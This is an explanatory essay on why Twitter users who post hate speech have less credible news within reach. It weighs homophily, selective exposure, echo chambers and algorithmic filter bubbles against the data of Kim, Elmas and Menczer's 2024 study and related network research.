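# Why hate speakers see less credible news: homophily, selective exposure, filter bubbles and the auditing of AI-ranked feeds

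## Homophily, selective exposure, echo chambers and filter bubbles: what each term claims

In *Toxic Synergy Between Hate Speech and Fake News Exposure* (2024), Kim, Elmas and Menczer found that people who post hate speech on Twitter (now X) tend to follow accounts that share fewer links to credible news than the accounts comparable users follow. This is a correlation, and several different causes could produce it.

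The terms homophily, selective exposure, echo chamber and filter bubble differ on who or what selects the information a person sees, though writers often treat them as synonyms. Homophily comes from 1950s sociology, and the best-known theory of selective exposure comes from psychology in the same decade. Echo chamber and filter bubble entered public debate with the web.

### Homophily

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the word "homophily" in a 1954 essay about friendship in a mixed-race housing project in Pittsburgh. *Homophily*, a history of the idea (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019), gives Lazarsfeld and Merton's definition, which is that friendships arise more readily between people who are "alike in some designated respect". The similarity could be in status, such as race or schooling, or in values, such as opinions on whether black and white tenants should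 live together. Friendship based on shared contempt for Muslims or Jews would count as value homophily.

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of research on homophily, defines the term as more frequent contact between similar people than between dissimilar people. Information travelling through a network therefore tends to stay local, because people who differ socially are also many links apart. A user whose acquaintances all ignore newspapers may seldom see a newspaper article, even if that user never decided to avoid them.

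The claim that similar people connect more often needs a baseline. McPherson and colleagues separate baseline homophily, which follows from the mix of people available, from inbreeding homophily, which is the excess over that mix. If 10 percent of a platform's accounts regularly post slurs, but 25 percent of the accounts one user follows do, then inbreeding homophily is 15 percentage points, because following accounts at random would give 10 percent.

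Even those 15 points need not reflect a preference. *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009) divides the total differently, into induced homophily, which random mixing within a person's groups would produce, and choice homophily, which is the remainder. If most schoolteachers are women and most investment bankers are men, most friendships at work will be between people of the same sex even if nobody considers sex when choosing friends. Suppose the user above found accounts to follow through a gaming forum where 22 percent of members post slurs. Induced homophily then accounts for 22 of the 25 points, and choice homophily for only 3. But this calculation takes the forum as given, and the user may have joined it for the people there. Kossinets and Watts make the same point about universities and parties. People choose their surroundings partly for whom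 they will meet there, and their earlier surroundings limit that choice too.

Platforms also affect who meets whom. Facebook suggests friends of friends as new contacts, and Kurgan and colleagues argue that this reinforces segregation in a network that is already segregated. The accounts a person follows therefore depend partly on recommendation software. Any similarity between that person and those accounts may also reflect influence, since people can grow more alike after they meet.

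### Selective exposure

Selective exposure is a person's own choice of information that fits their existing views or tastes. The classic explanation is cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against what one knows. According to an overview by the reference publisher EBSCO, Festinger's two basic hypotheses were that this discomfort moves people to reduce it and that, while it lasts, they "actively avoid situations and information which would likely increase the dissonance". Festinger's example was a smoker who eagerly reads attacks on the research linking smoking to disease and skips articles that praise that research.

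Selective exposure differs from homophily in that readers choose information rather than people. On Twitter the two overlap, because following a newspaper's account both creates a network tie and selects a source of news.

The theory fits the puzzle imperfectly. A person may seek out agreeable articles without avoiding disagreeable ones. Dissonance also arises from news that contradicts a belief, whether or not the outlet is credible. A hate speaker (in this research, a user with at least one post that annotators labelled as hate speech) therefore has a dissonance motive to avoid a careful newspaper only so far as its reporting contradicts the hateful belief. Freedman and Sears raised another difficulty in 1965, which they called de facto selectivity. Audiences may consume mostly agreeable news because their surroundings supply little else. An apparent preference for such news could then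 result from the company a person keeps.

### Echo chambers

In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned of the "Daily Me", a term from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT for a news package in which the reader has chosen every component in advance. Sunstein worried that such readers would lose the chance encounters with unfamiliar topics and opinions that newspapers and broadcasters had supplied.

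In *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, an extract from the book *Republic.com*, Sunstein wrote that like-minded people tend to hold a more extreme version of their original view after discussing it together, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Members hear a lopsided pool of arguments, and they also shift their positions to look good to each other. Sunstein expected this of racial hate groups as well as milder ones, and wrote that too many people were hearing "louder echoes of their own voices". Self-sorting is still central to the later book *#Republic*. In *A prison of our own design*, Sunstein (2017) writes that people who sort themselves into like-minded communities put their own freedom at risk.

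An echo chamber in Sunstein's sense is a social setting in which people mostly meet views they already share. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, C. Thi Nguyen (2018) reserves the term for a community whose members have learned to distrust all outside sources. Nguyen calls a setting that merely lacks outside voices an epistemic bubble, and observes that Sunstein largely describes these bubbles. More links to credible news might help someone in an epistemic bubble, but a member of an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense would dismiss them. Counting the links people post doesn't distinguish the two groups, because a link someone posts to mock an article counts as much as one posted in earnest.

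### Filter bubbles

*Cause for Concern*, an extract from Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, shifted attention from people to software. Pariser wrote that websites run "prediction engines", which predict what a user will want next from what that user has done and what similar users like. Each person ends up with a "unique universe of information".

Pariser named three ways a filter bubble differs from a partisan magazine or a niche cable channel. Each user is alone in the bubble. The bubble is invisible, because sites do not disclose what they assume about a user. Users also do not choose to enter it, whereas a viewer who turns on Fox News can guess what slant to expect.

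A filter bubble is a narrowing of the information a user sees, caused by algorithmic personalisation. If the accounts a user follows post almost nothing but hostile remarks about Muslims, and the feed shows those remarks in the same proportion, the user's information is very narrow, but ranking did not narrow it. Users' own tastes still influence ranking, however. Engagement ranking orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will like, reply to, share or linger on them, and those predictions are based largely on people's past behaviour.

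### The path from a post to a reader

A post passes through several stages before it can affect anyone:

1. It exists somewhere on the platform.
2. An account that the user follows has posted it. All posts of this kind together are the user's *potential exposure*.
3. The platform places it in the user's feed. These posts are the user's *feed exposure*.
4. The user reads it.
5. The user acts on it, for instance by liking, sharing or answering it.

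Users may also see posts from accounts they don't follow, either because the platform recommends them or because the user finds them by searching. Kim and colleagues list both among the limits of using followed accounts' posts as a stand-in for what a person saw. They add that users miss many of the posts that followed accounts publish.

| Term | Who or what selects | Place on the path |
|---|---|---|
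| Homophily | The user, choosing people, within limits set by circumstances and contact suggestions | Stage 1 to stage 2 |
| Selective exposure | The user, choosing information | Stage 1 to stage 2, when the user follows news outlets; stage 3 to stages 4 and 5 |
| Echo chamber | People who sort themselves into groups | No single step; it describes the setting that results |
| Filter bubble | The platform's software | The step into stage 3 |

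Later stages also affect earlier ones. A like at stage 5 can change what the software places in the feed tomorrow, and a recommended post can lead the user to follow its author. A difference at stage 2 may therefore result partly from ranking in earlier months.

### How researchers label hate speech and credible news

Labels for hate speech usually start with human readers. Kim and colleagues used two existing collections of tweets. For the first, 120 annotators labelled 5,880 tweets that contained the words "Asians", "Blacks", "Jews", "Latinos" or "Muslims". Between three and seven people read each tweet, and the majority labelled 357 tweets, about 6 percent, as hate speech. The second collection held 6,941 tweets about Jews. Two experts read each tweet, applied the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, and discussed disagreements until they reached a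 consensus. They labelled 1,250 tweets, or 18 percent, as hateful. This collection included tweets with derogatory terms, which probably explains part of the higher share.

A majority vote hides how close the vote was, because a tweet that two of three annotators found hateful gets the same label as one that all of seven annotators found hateful. Discussion between experts avoids that problem, but it is slow.

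To label millions of posts, researchers use classifiers, programs that learn from annotated examples to estimate how likely a new post is to be hateful. Because hateful posts are rare, even a low error rate can make most flags wrong. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts are hateful, a classifier that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 900 hateful posts and 4,950 harmless ones, so only about 15 percent of its flags are right. A study that treated every flagged author as a hate speaker would then consist mostly of people who aren't hate speakers.

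Both methods label individual posts, and researchers then apply the label to the person who wrote the post. A single post labeled as hate is enough to classify someone as a hate speaker. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison group may include people who posted hate in tweets that no annotator read.

Credibility labels apply to whole sites because checking every article would take far too long. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scores each site from 0 to 100 based on nine journalistic criteria. Kim and colleagues treat a site with a score below 60 as a low-credibility source. Each article gets its site's label regardless of its own accuracy, so a false report in a well-rated newspaper counts as credible. A rumour posted without a link gets no score.

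Researchers then have to choose whether to measure low-credibility news as a count or a share. If *L* is the number of links to low-credibility sources among the posts a user could see, and *C* is the number of links to credible ones, the low-credibility share is *L*/(*L* + *C*). A user with 10 low-credibility links and 90 credible ones has a share of 10 percent. If the credible links fall to 40, the share doubles to 20 percent, although the number of low-credibility links is still 10.

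### Rival explanations of the gap

At least five explanations are in play, and more than one of them may be true.

One explanation is that hate speakers may choose to follow people who share their hostility, or their hobbies, and see whatever news those people happen to post. If so, the full gap should already be present at stage 2, before any ranking. Hate speakers should follow each other more often than they would if they chose at random from the available accounts, and their ties should also look unusual in ways unrelated to news. Given the same articles to choose from, they should choose much as other users do.

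A taste in news implies the opposite on that last point. Kim and colleagues suggest a version of this, that inclination or ideology may draw hate speakers to low-credibility outlets. If so, hate speakers should choose differently even when shown the same news, and the difference should also appear off the platform, in the sites they visit directly and the searches they type. A liking for low-credibility sites should raise *L*, and indifference or hostility to mainstream news should lower *C*.

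If ranking explains the gap, the gap must grow between stage 2 and stage 3. Hate speakers' feeds should differ from other users' feeds by more than the posts from the accounts each group follows differ. That extra difference should vanish when the platform switches everyone to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Two accounts that follow the same people but like different posts should receive increasingly different feeds. A gap at stage 2 alone is weak evidence for this explanation, since ranking could have caused it only if earlier feeds influenced whom users later followed.

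Causation may also run the other way, with poor information leading to hateful views. Kim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which misinformation reinforces existing prejudice and so feeds hate speech. If so, a change in the news people see should come before a change in what they post, and improving that news in an experiment should reduce their hate speech. Time order alone is weak evidence, because someone may have been hostile for years before posting the one tweet that annotators read.

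Finally, a third factor may produce both the hate speech and the thin supply of credible news. Unless researchers assign exposure at random, people with different exposure usually differ in other ways too, as *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) explains. Partisanship, age and activity are obvious candidates. A user who follows 3,000 busy accounts, for example, will have more links of every kind within reach than a user who follows 80. If a third factor is responsible, the gap should shrink towards zero among users of the same party, age and level of activity. Activity should mainly affect the number of credible news links a user sees, and much less their share of all links. Partisanship is harder to control for because hostility to a minority may lead someone to a party whose supporters then shape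 what that person reads. In that case, comparing only users of the same party would remove part of the effect under study.

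## What the study of hate speakers on Twitter found

Kim and colleagues drew 630 hate speakers at random from the users who had posted the labelled tweets. They drew a control group of 630 other users from the same collections, who had written about the same ethnic and religious groups in tweets that annotators judged not hateful. For each user, they listed the accounts that user followed, up to the 5,000 most recent, and collected what those accounts had posted in the 100 days before the user's labelled tweet.

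The dataset contained 104 million posts, 48.6 million from the 943,671 accounts that hate speakers followed and 55.4 million from the 960,752 accounts that controls followed. Only 3.4 percent of the posts linked to one of the 5,224 news sites that NewsGuard had rated. Kim and colleagues excluded 75 users because the accounts they followed had posted fewer than 10 of these links, leaving 590 hate speakers and 595 controls.

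For the median hate speaker, 7.3 percent of the news links within reach led to low-credibility sources, compared with 4.0 percent for the median control. Kim and colleagues compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all users by their share of low-credibility links and checks whether members of one group tend to rank higher. The test gave p < 0.001, meaning that if the groups did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large less than once in a thousand tries.

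All these figures describe potential exposure. Kim and colleagues never saw anyone's feed, and they write that reconstructing feeds was impossible even when researchers still had access to Twitter's data interface. We therefore cannot determine from the study how Twitter ranked the posts.

### Fewer credible links

When Kim and colleagues counted links instead of comparing percentages, the number of low-credibility links did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.36), but hate speakers had fewer credible links (p < 0.001). The difference between 7.3 and 4.0 percent therefore does not show that hate speakers had almost twice as much fake news available to them.

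Suppose a control user has 500 news links within reach, 480 to credible sources and 20 to low-credibility ones, so the low-credibility share is 4 percent. If a hate speaker also has 20 low-credibility links but only 254 credible ones, the share is 7.3 percent. A user with all 480 credible links would need 38 low-credibility ones to reach the same share. The percentage alone doesn't show whether someone is short of ordinary news or has found extra bad news, and the two would need different remedies. Kim and colleagues conclude that promoting reliable information may matter as much as removing misinformation.

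The study found good evidence of a shortage of credible news but no clear evidence of a surplus of low-credibility links. The p-value of 0.36 doesn't prove that the two groups had equal numbers of low-credibility links, because 1,185 users may have been too few to reveal a modest difference.

Shares are also unstable when the total is small. For a user with 10 news links, one extra low-credibility link moves the share by about ten points. To address this, *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* (Vilella, Semeraro and colleagues, 2022) combines the share of unreliable links a user posts with the user's total number of links, relative to the busiest user in the data. If the busiest user posted 1,000 links, someone who posted one link, to an unreliable site, scores 0.002 out of 1, while someone who posted 500 links, half of them unreliable, scores 0.5. This index suits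 a search for habitual spreaders, but it would not have helped here because it still merges the two counts that need to stay separate.

Hate speakers followed about as many accounts as controls did, but the accounts hate speakers followed posted 12 percent less in total. That could explain part of the gap in credible links, but not the gap in shares.

Kim and colleagues' totals for post popularity allow a rough check. Hate speakers had 876,123 very popular or very unpopular posts within reach, and controls had 1,230,672. The paper describes these as low-credibility posts, but they would then make up 60 percent of all the rated links, which is hard to reconcile with median low-credibility shares of 7.3 and 4.0 percent. The totals presumably cover rated news of any credibility. If so, the accounts that hate speakers followed posted 12 percent less overall but about 29 percent fewer of these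 news links, so news was also a smaller part of what they posted. A few users who follow thousands of accounts could distort these totals, so this is suggestive at best.

### Target groups, popularity and political slant

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison for each group that the tweets mentioned.

| Group mentioned | Hate speakers | Controls | Hate speakers' low-credibility share | Hate speakers' number of links |
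|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 444 | 502 | Higher (p < 0.001) | Fewer credible (p = 0.036) |
| Muslims | 74 | 34 | Higher (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Blacks | 68 | 35 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Latinos | 23 | 34 | No significant difference | Fewer credible (p < 0.01) and fewer low-credibility (p = 0.02) |
| Asians | 21 | 25 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

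The share was significantly higher only for people who had posted hate about Jews or Muslims. The smaller groups had only 21 to 74 hate speakers each, so the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the lack of significant results for Blacks, Latinos and Asians is little evidence either way. People who had posted hate about Latinos had less news of both kinds within reach, as one would expect if they followed accounts that post little news.

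The difference also depended on how popular the posts were. Hate speakers had a higher share of low-credibility news among posts with fewer than 10 likes and retweets (p < 0.001), but not among posts with more than 500 (p = 0.22). Other cut-offs gave the same pattern, so viral fake news was about equally available to both groups. Kim and colleagues point out that fact-checkers are less likely to examine obscure posts. But posts with so few likes and retweets probably had few readers, so the gap may come mostly from posts the hate speakers never saw.

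NewsGuard also sorts sites by politics, from far left to far right. A larger share of hate speakers' news came from low-credibility sites on the far left (p < 0.001), the moderate right (p = 0.011) and the far right (p = 0.012), but the pattern varied by target. People who had posted hate about Muslims had a higher share of low-credibility news from the right, especially the far right. For those who had posted hate about Latinos, the sources also leaned right, though the far-right difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). For antisemitic posters, the difference was in sources on the far left (p < 0.001) and the moderate left (p = 0.018).

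How the antisemitic tweets were collected probably explains much of that last result. Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023), in *Antisemitic Messages?*, searched Twitter for the words "Jews" and "Israel" and for two slurs, one of which joins "Zionist" to "Nazi". Of the 1,250 antisemitic tweets in the collection, 467 came from the search for that slur and 203 from the search for "Israel", together more than half. Many of the people who posted these tweets may have had politics that also led them to far-left outlets hostile to Israel. A collection built around far-right slurs might well have given the opposite result.

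### How well the two groups match

Seventy percent of the hate speakers had targeted Jews, so the headline result is mostly about antisemitic posters. People who wrote about Black people or Muslims make up 23 percent of the hate speakers but only 11 percent of the controls. If people who discuss those subjects tend to follow accounts that share less news, this imbalance accounts for some of the overall shortage of credible links. Consistent with this, the evidence for the shortage is weaker among people who wrote about Jews (p = 0.036) than in the whole sample (p < 0.001), although they make up three quarters of all the users.

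Hate speakers and controls were often talking about different things. The slur that joins "Zionist" to "Nazi" appeared in 37 percent of the antisemitic tweets that Jikeli and colleagues collected, but in about 1 percent of the rest. So the typical comparison may be between an angry opponent of Israel and someone who mentioned Jews in passing.

The tweets also differ in date. Going by the sample sizes that Jikeli and colleagues publish, about 39 percent of the antisemitic tweets date from 2019, against 18 percent of the rest. People probably shared more news in 2020 because of the pandemic and the American presidential election. Each user's 100 days end with that user's own tweet, so hate speakers may have fewer credible links partly because more of their tweets came from 2019. Kim and colleagues do not report matching users on date. They also did not match them on partisanship, age or how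 active they were, although they cite earlier research in which older and more conservative people were more vulnerable to fake news.

Kim and colleagues write that their design ensures that exposure came before the hate speech, but it ensures only that the posts did. They started from tweets that annotators had already labelled, and Twitter's interface listed the accounts a user followed at the time of the request, without the dates when the user had followed them. Someone who posted a slur in 2019 may have followed many of these accounts a year or two later. The lists would also be missing any accounts that Twitter had suspended in the meantime, which could hide low-credibility posts in particular.

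Annotators can also misjudge the single tweet behind the label "hate speaker". In the antisemitism collection, their agreement before discussion was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance). They then dropped the tweets they could not agree on. The other collection, the Institute for the Study of Contemporary Antisemitism's *Hate Speech and Bias against Asians, Blacks, Jews, Latines, and Muslims* (2023), relied on undergraduates taking a course on the subject. Random mistakes put some hate speakers among the controls and some controls among the hate speakers, which would usually shrink a gap between the groups rather than create one. Both collections also contain only tweets that were still online, so people whose hateful posts Twitter had removed are under-represented, and their habits may differ.

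Finally, there are a lot of tests. Counting the comparisons by share, number of links, target, popularity and slant gives about 44. If no real differences existed, roughly two of them would still come out below 0.05 by luck. The usual safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and Kim and colleagues do not report using it or any other. Two of the three later did so, when Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, applied it to 66 tests of toxic language. With 44 tests the threshold would be about 0.0011. These results would pass:

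- the higher low-credibility share among all hate speakers and among antisemitic posters
- the smaller number of credible links among all hate speakers
- the higher low-credibility share among unpopular posts
- the far-left result, both overall and for antisemitic posters
- the far-right result for people who targeted Muslims

The higher overall share for people who targeted Muslims probably would not pass the correction, and neither would any result about Latinos. The correction is strict, and a result can fail it and still be true, but failing it does suggest putting little weight on the smaller breakdowns.

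### The explanations Kim and colleagues offer

Kim and colleagues suggest two explanations: a feedback loop between misinformation and prejudice, and a taste for low-credibility outlets. Both fit the higher share, but they don't fit the counts very well, because both imply more low-credibility links and the study found no clear sign of more.

The counts fit better with hate speakers being indifferent or hostile to mainstream news, or choosing whom to follow for reasons unrelated to news, than with the misinformation explanation. On the last possibility, Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that hateful users are unusually well connected to each other, but they did not test for this in their own sample. The misinformation explanation could be adapted by supposing that credible news normally keeps prejudice in check, but the study did not test that idea either.

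The study appeared as a preprint in April 2024 and then in the proceedings of a workshop on online social threats at that year's ICWSM, a conference on web and social media research. A longer journal version does not seem to have followed. Kim and colleagues did not release their data, citing privacy and changes in X's policies, so others cannot rerun the comparison with users matched on date or party.

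### Other studies of hateful language and poor sources

The closest parallel is *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (Mosleh and Rand, 2022), which also inferred exposure from the accounts people follow. It gave a falsity score to each of 816 public figures and organisations that had at least three statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Scores ran from 0, if every rated statement was true, to 1. A user's exposure score was the average falsity score of the rated accounts they followed. Users with higher exposure scores used more toxic language, as measured by Perspective, an automated rating tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. The standardised coefficient was 0.129, so a user one standard deviation above average in exposure was on average about an eighth of a standard deviation above average in toxicity.

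Mosleh and Rand then controlled for estimated ideology, which the hate speaker study did not do, and the coefficient rose to 0.319. This is evidence against partisanship alone producing the link, at least for toxic language. But they estimated both ideology and the exposure score from the accounts users followed, and the two correlated strongly, so separating them depends on users for whom they diverge. The exposure score is also an average, which is ambiguous in the same way as a share, because it can rise when a user follows more dishonest politicians or fewer honest ones.

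Mosleh, Cole and Rand (2024), in *Misinformation and harmful language are interconnected, rather than distinct, challenges*, studied what people share, using 8.7 million posts from 6,832 Twitter users. Of those posts, 198,508 linked to rated news sites. Users who shared lower-quality sources also used more harmful language, a category that includes insults and disrespect as well as attacks on groups. The standardised coefficient was 0.135, and it was 0.134 when they looked only at posts without news links, so the hostility doesn't come just from the wording of bad headlines.

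Mosleh and colleagues controlled for political affiliation, age, gender, numbers of followers and followed accounts, total posts and the chance that the account was a bot. This lowered the coefficient from 0.135 to 0.097, so these differences account for a little over a quarter of the association. That is some reassurance about the hate speaker study, whose groups were not matched. But the link is weak, since a coefficient of 0.135 corresponds to less than 2 percent of the variation between users. They also warn that harmful language is a poor sign of misinformation, because most posts contain none, whether their quality is high or low. Their sample included only people who followed at least three major political figures or organisations. It therefore left out people who ignore politics, who might be the ones who see little credible news.

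Mosleh and colleagues also compared 14,617 headlines from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact, and found more harmful language in false headlines than in true ones. *Investigating the Hate–Credibility Nexus Across Datasets and Content Formats* repeats the analysis with newer tools for scoring hate, which raised the variation explained from 0.7 to 4.4 percent. But on WELFake, another collection of news, the same method showed more hate in real news than in low-credibility content. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so even their true headlines may be unusual. These results don't affect the finding about users, who might be hostile in their own words whatever the articles contain.

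Outside Twitter the evidence is more mixed. Cinelli, Pelicon and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of online hate and misinformation*, studied about 1.3 million Italian comments on YouTube videos about COVID-19. They trained a classifier to mark each comment as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent, and used a list from the Italian communications regulator to identify "questionable" channels, those likely to spread misinformation. The mix of comments was much the same under questionable and reliable channels. But about 23 percent of comments by people who commented mainly on reliable channels were unacceptable, against 17 percent for people who commented mainly on questionable ones.

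That comparison included only people who had commented at least once on each kind of channel, so it left out everyone who stuck to reliable channels, probably a very large group. People also tended to be ruder under videos from the side they did not favour, and a comment may be an attack on the video. So the study measures quarrels more than the news that reaches people. Cinelli and colleagues also found almost no active users who posted only hateful comments, and concluded that ordinary users are occasionally provoked into writing them. Many of the 630 hate speakers on Twitter may likewise be ordinary users who were provoked into a hateful post.

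*Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2025) found that unreliable information predicts more toxicity on Reddit. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) found no significant relationship between how toxic users were and how reliable their news was on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to Twitter. But Bluesky had hardly any unreliable news to study in early 2024. Low-credibility links appeared in 0.08 percent of posts, and ten accounts had posted 62 percent of those links. *Angry but Accurate* (2026), a study of people who challenge misinformation on Twitter, reviews the field and describes the relationship between toxic posts and false claims as inconsistent and not always significant.

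Elmas and Menczer returned to the question with other co-authors in the 2026 study of the Israel-Hamas war. They identified 11 groups of accounts that appeared to coordinate their tweets, and tested whether the more toxic groups also spread more misleading posts. The correlation was 0.32 and not significant. The most toxic group had none of the 12 misleading posts they identified, while a group that promoted a fact-checking organisation had five, in language milder than average. They report that they did not find the earlier relationship, but the test was weak because with 11 groups a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be significant. The data also excluded tweets with racist or derogatory keywords, and coordinated campaigns may behave quite differently from individuals who follow whomever they like.

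## Network studies: who hate speakers follow

For homophily to explain why hate speakers have less credible news available to them, they must follow accounts like their own more often than other users do, and those accounts must post less credible news than the accounts other users follow.

The size of the gap depends on how many more hateful accounts hate speakers follow and how many fewer credible links those accounts post. Suppose that 20 percent of the accounts a hate speaker follows are hateful, compared with 5 percent for a control user, and that a hateful account posts half as many credible links as any other account. If someone who follows no hateful accounts receives 100 credible links, the hate speaker receives 90 and the control user 97.5, a shortfall of about 8 percent. If hateful accounts posted no credible links, the shortfall would still be only 16 percent.

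Judging by Kim and colleagues' totals, hate speakers had, very roughly, 29 percent fewer news links within reach. Shared hatred could explain this gap only if hateful accounts made up much more than 20 percent of the accounts hate speakers follow. Otherwise, the non-hateful accounts they follow must also post fewer news links, perhaps because hate speakers share other tastes with them.

### A measure of homophily

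The excess of in-group ties over chance, in percentage points, is hard to compare between groups of different sizes. A common index corrects for this:

*H* = (*s* − *w*)/(1 − *w*)

Here *s* is the share of a group's ties that stay within the group, and *w* is the group's share of the population. The numerator is how far *s* exceeds the share expected from random mixing, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. *H* is 0 if people mix at random, 1 if every tie stays inside the group, and negative if members avoid each other.

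If hateful users are 5 percent of a platform and 20 percent of their ties go to each other, *H* is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16. A group that makes up 80 percent of a platform and has 95 percent of its ties inside the group also has an excess of 15 points, but its *H* is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, because its excess would be only 20 points if it were completely separate.

Many studies report a ratio instead, such as "four times as often as chance" for the first group. The ratio can be very large for a small group even when most of its ties lead outside the group. If a group is 0.1 percent of a platform and 5 percent of its ties are internal, the ratio is 50 but *H* is only 0.05.

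### Clusters of hateful users

The best data on follow ties comes from Gab, a lightly moderated network that attracted people banned from Twitter. In *Spread of hate speech in online social media*, Mathew, Dutt and colleagues (2018) collected 21 million posts made by 341,332 Gab users between October 2016 and June 2018. They labelled 1,055 users hateful and 62,827 non-hateful. Follow ties among the hateful users were about 20 times as dense as those among the non-hateful users, and a hateful user was 22.75 times as likely to follow another hateful user as a non-hateful one.

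The reported numbers of ties suggest that this last figure compares the chance of following any one hateful account with the chance of following any one non-hateful account. Hateful users still mostly followed non-hateful accounts, because there were so many more of them. Hateful users made up 1.65 percent of the labelled group but received about 27.6 percent of hateful users' ties within it, so *H* is about 0.26.

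By the same counts, non-hateful users also sent a surprisingly large share of their ties, about 9 percent, to hateful accounts, probably because those accounts were so active, with a mean of 10 posts a day against 0.7. If hateful accounts posted no credible news, the difference between 27.6 and 9 percent of ties would leave hateful users with about 20 percent fewer credible links than other users. Gab isn't Twitter, but even on Gab, homophily based on hate alone would be unlikely to produce a 29 percent shortage.

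The labelling method also created some of the clustering, because it tended to drop hateful users who reposted outsiders. Mathew and colleagues began with 1,863 users who had each written at least ten posts containing slurs, and gave them a score of 1 and everyone else 0. They then updated the scores five times, each time averaging a user's score with the scores of the people that user reposted. Anyone who ended at 0.75 or above counted as hateful. A user who wrote 90 posts full of slurs and reposted 10 posts from accounts that stayed at 0 would end at 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, and lose the label. At least 808 of the original 1,863 users lost it.

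The main evidence for Twitter concerns retweets. Horta Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, sampled 100,386 users in October 2017. Crowdsourced annotators read the profiles of 4,972 of them and judged 544 to be hateful. About 41 percent of the hateful users' retweets were of other hateful users, compared with about 3 percent of the retweets by users judged normal.

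Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the 41 percent as 71 times what chance would produce. That multiple depends heavily on treating the 95,000 unannotated users as non-hateful. If 5 percent of the whole sample were hateful, the multiple would drop to about 8, but *H* would fall only from 0.41 to 0.38.

They also chose whom to annotate partly by how closely retweets connected users to people who used hate groups' vocabulary. This probably raised the measured clustering, though less than on Gab, because human readers made the final judgement. Retweets are also an imperfect guide to follows. People can retweet only what they have seen, so these figures may partly reflect what Twitter placed in their feeds.

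Goel, Sahnan and colleagues (2023) compared three platforms in *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion*, treating replies on Reddit and reposts on the other two as ties between users.

| Platform | Period | Users | Posts | Correlation between hatefulness and a central position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 2019 | 97,349 | 851,002 | 0.68 |
| Twitter | April to June 2019 | 6.7 million | 31.5 million | 0.30 |
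| Gab | October 2020 to September 2021 | 29,066 | 322,561 | 0.77 |

Hateful users tended to be in the densely connected core of each network, and their posts attracted more hateful participants than other people's posts. Goel and colleagues defined an echo chamber as a set of users who post on several of the same topics and interact with one another. Highly hateful users started larger chains of replies or reposts than other people, but only if they belonged to an echo chamber. On Reddit, 58 percent of the participants in a chain came from echo chambers if the user who started it belonged to one, compared with 40 percent if that user did not.

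Goel and colleagues classed users as highly hateful if classifiers had flagged five or more of their posts. People who post a lot reach that threshold more easily. They also have more interactions, which could put them in the core whatever their views. The researchers found that hatefulness was almost unrelated to follower numbers and account age on Twitter and Gab, but those are poor substitutes for the number of posts.

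All three studies suggest clustering, though its strength on Twitter is uncertain. They all predate Twitter's renaming as X. In their review, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that evidence linking digital media with homophily came mostly from Twitter and was somewhat less consistent than the evidence on trust or polarisation.

### What the followed accounts post

There is less evidence for the second link. A direct test would identify the hateful accounts that hate speakers follow and count how often those accounts link to credible news. Kim and colleagues did not report such a test, and the clustering studies did not rate news sources.

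The closest evidence comes from Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who found that hateful users put fewer web links in each tweet than normal users did, as did the people directly connected to them by retweets. Someone who follows such accounts will see fewer links of every kind per post. This is consistent with seeing fewer credible links without seeing more low-credibility ones. But the study counted all web links, not just news, and hateful users also tweeted more often, so they may not have posted fewer links in total.

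Mosleh, Cole and Rand similarly found that hostile users share slightly worse sources, but the link was weak and concerns the quality of news rather than the amount.

One possible mechanism is that people adjust what they post to suit their followers. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, studied 1,308 Twitter users and ran two online experiments with 1,735 and 1,637 people. Partisans shared news that suited their side because they expected like-minded followers to approve, and they held back news that might upset followers who disagreed. In a hostile cluster, someone who posts an accurate report that reflects well on the hated group might lose some goodwill. This is an extrapolation, since the study was about partisan news, which can be credible.

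### Chosen ties and supplied ties

Clustering may reflect opportunity as well as preference. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) tested for preference while controlling for opportunity in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*. They created eight Twitter accounts that looked human and differed only in which American party they supported and how strongly. They then randomly assigned 842 users to receive a follow from one of the accounts and recorded who followed back.

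Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other party, a difference of about 9 percentage points. Democrats and Republicans showed this preference equally. The accounts were strangers to the users and were assigned at random, so neither existing friendships nor Twitter's suggestions can explain the result. Twitter stopped the experiment after two days, well short of the planned 6,000 users, but the effect was still large enough to detect.

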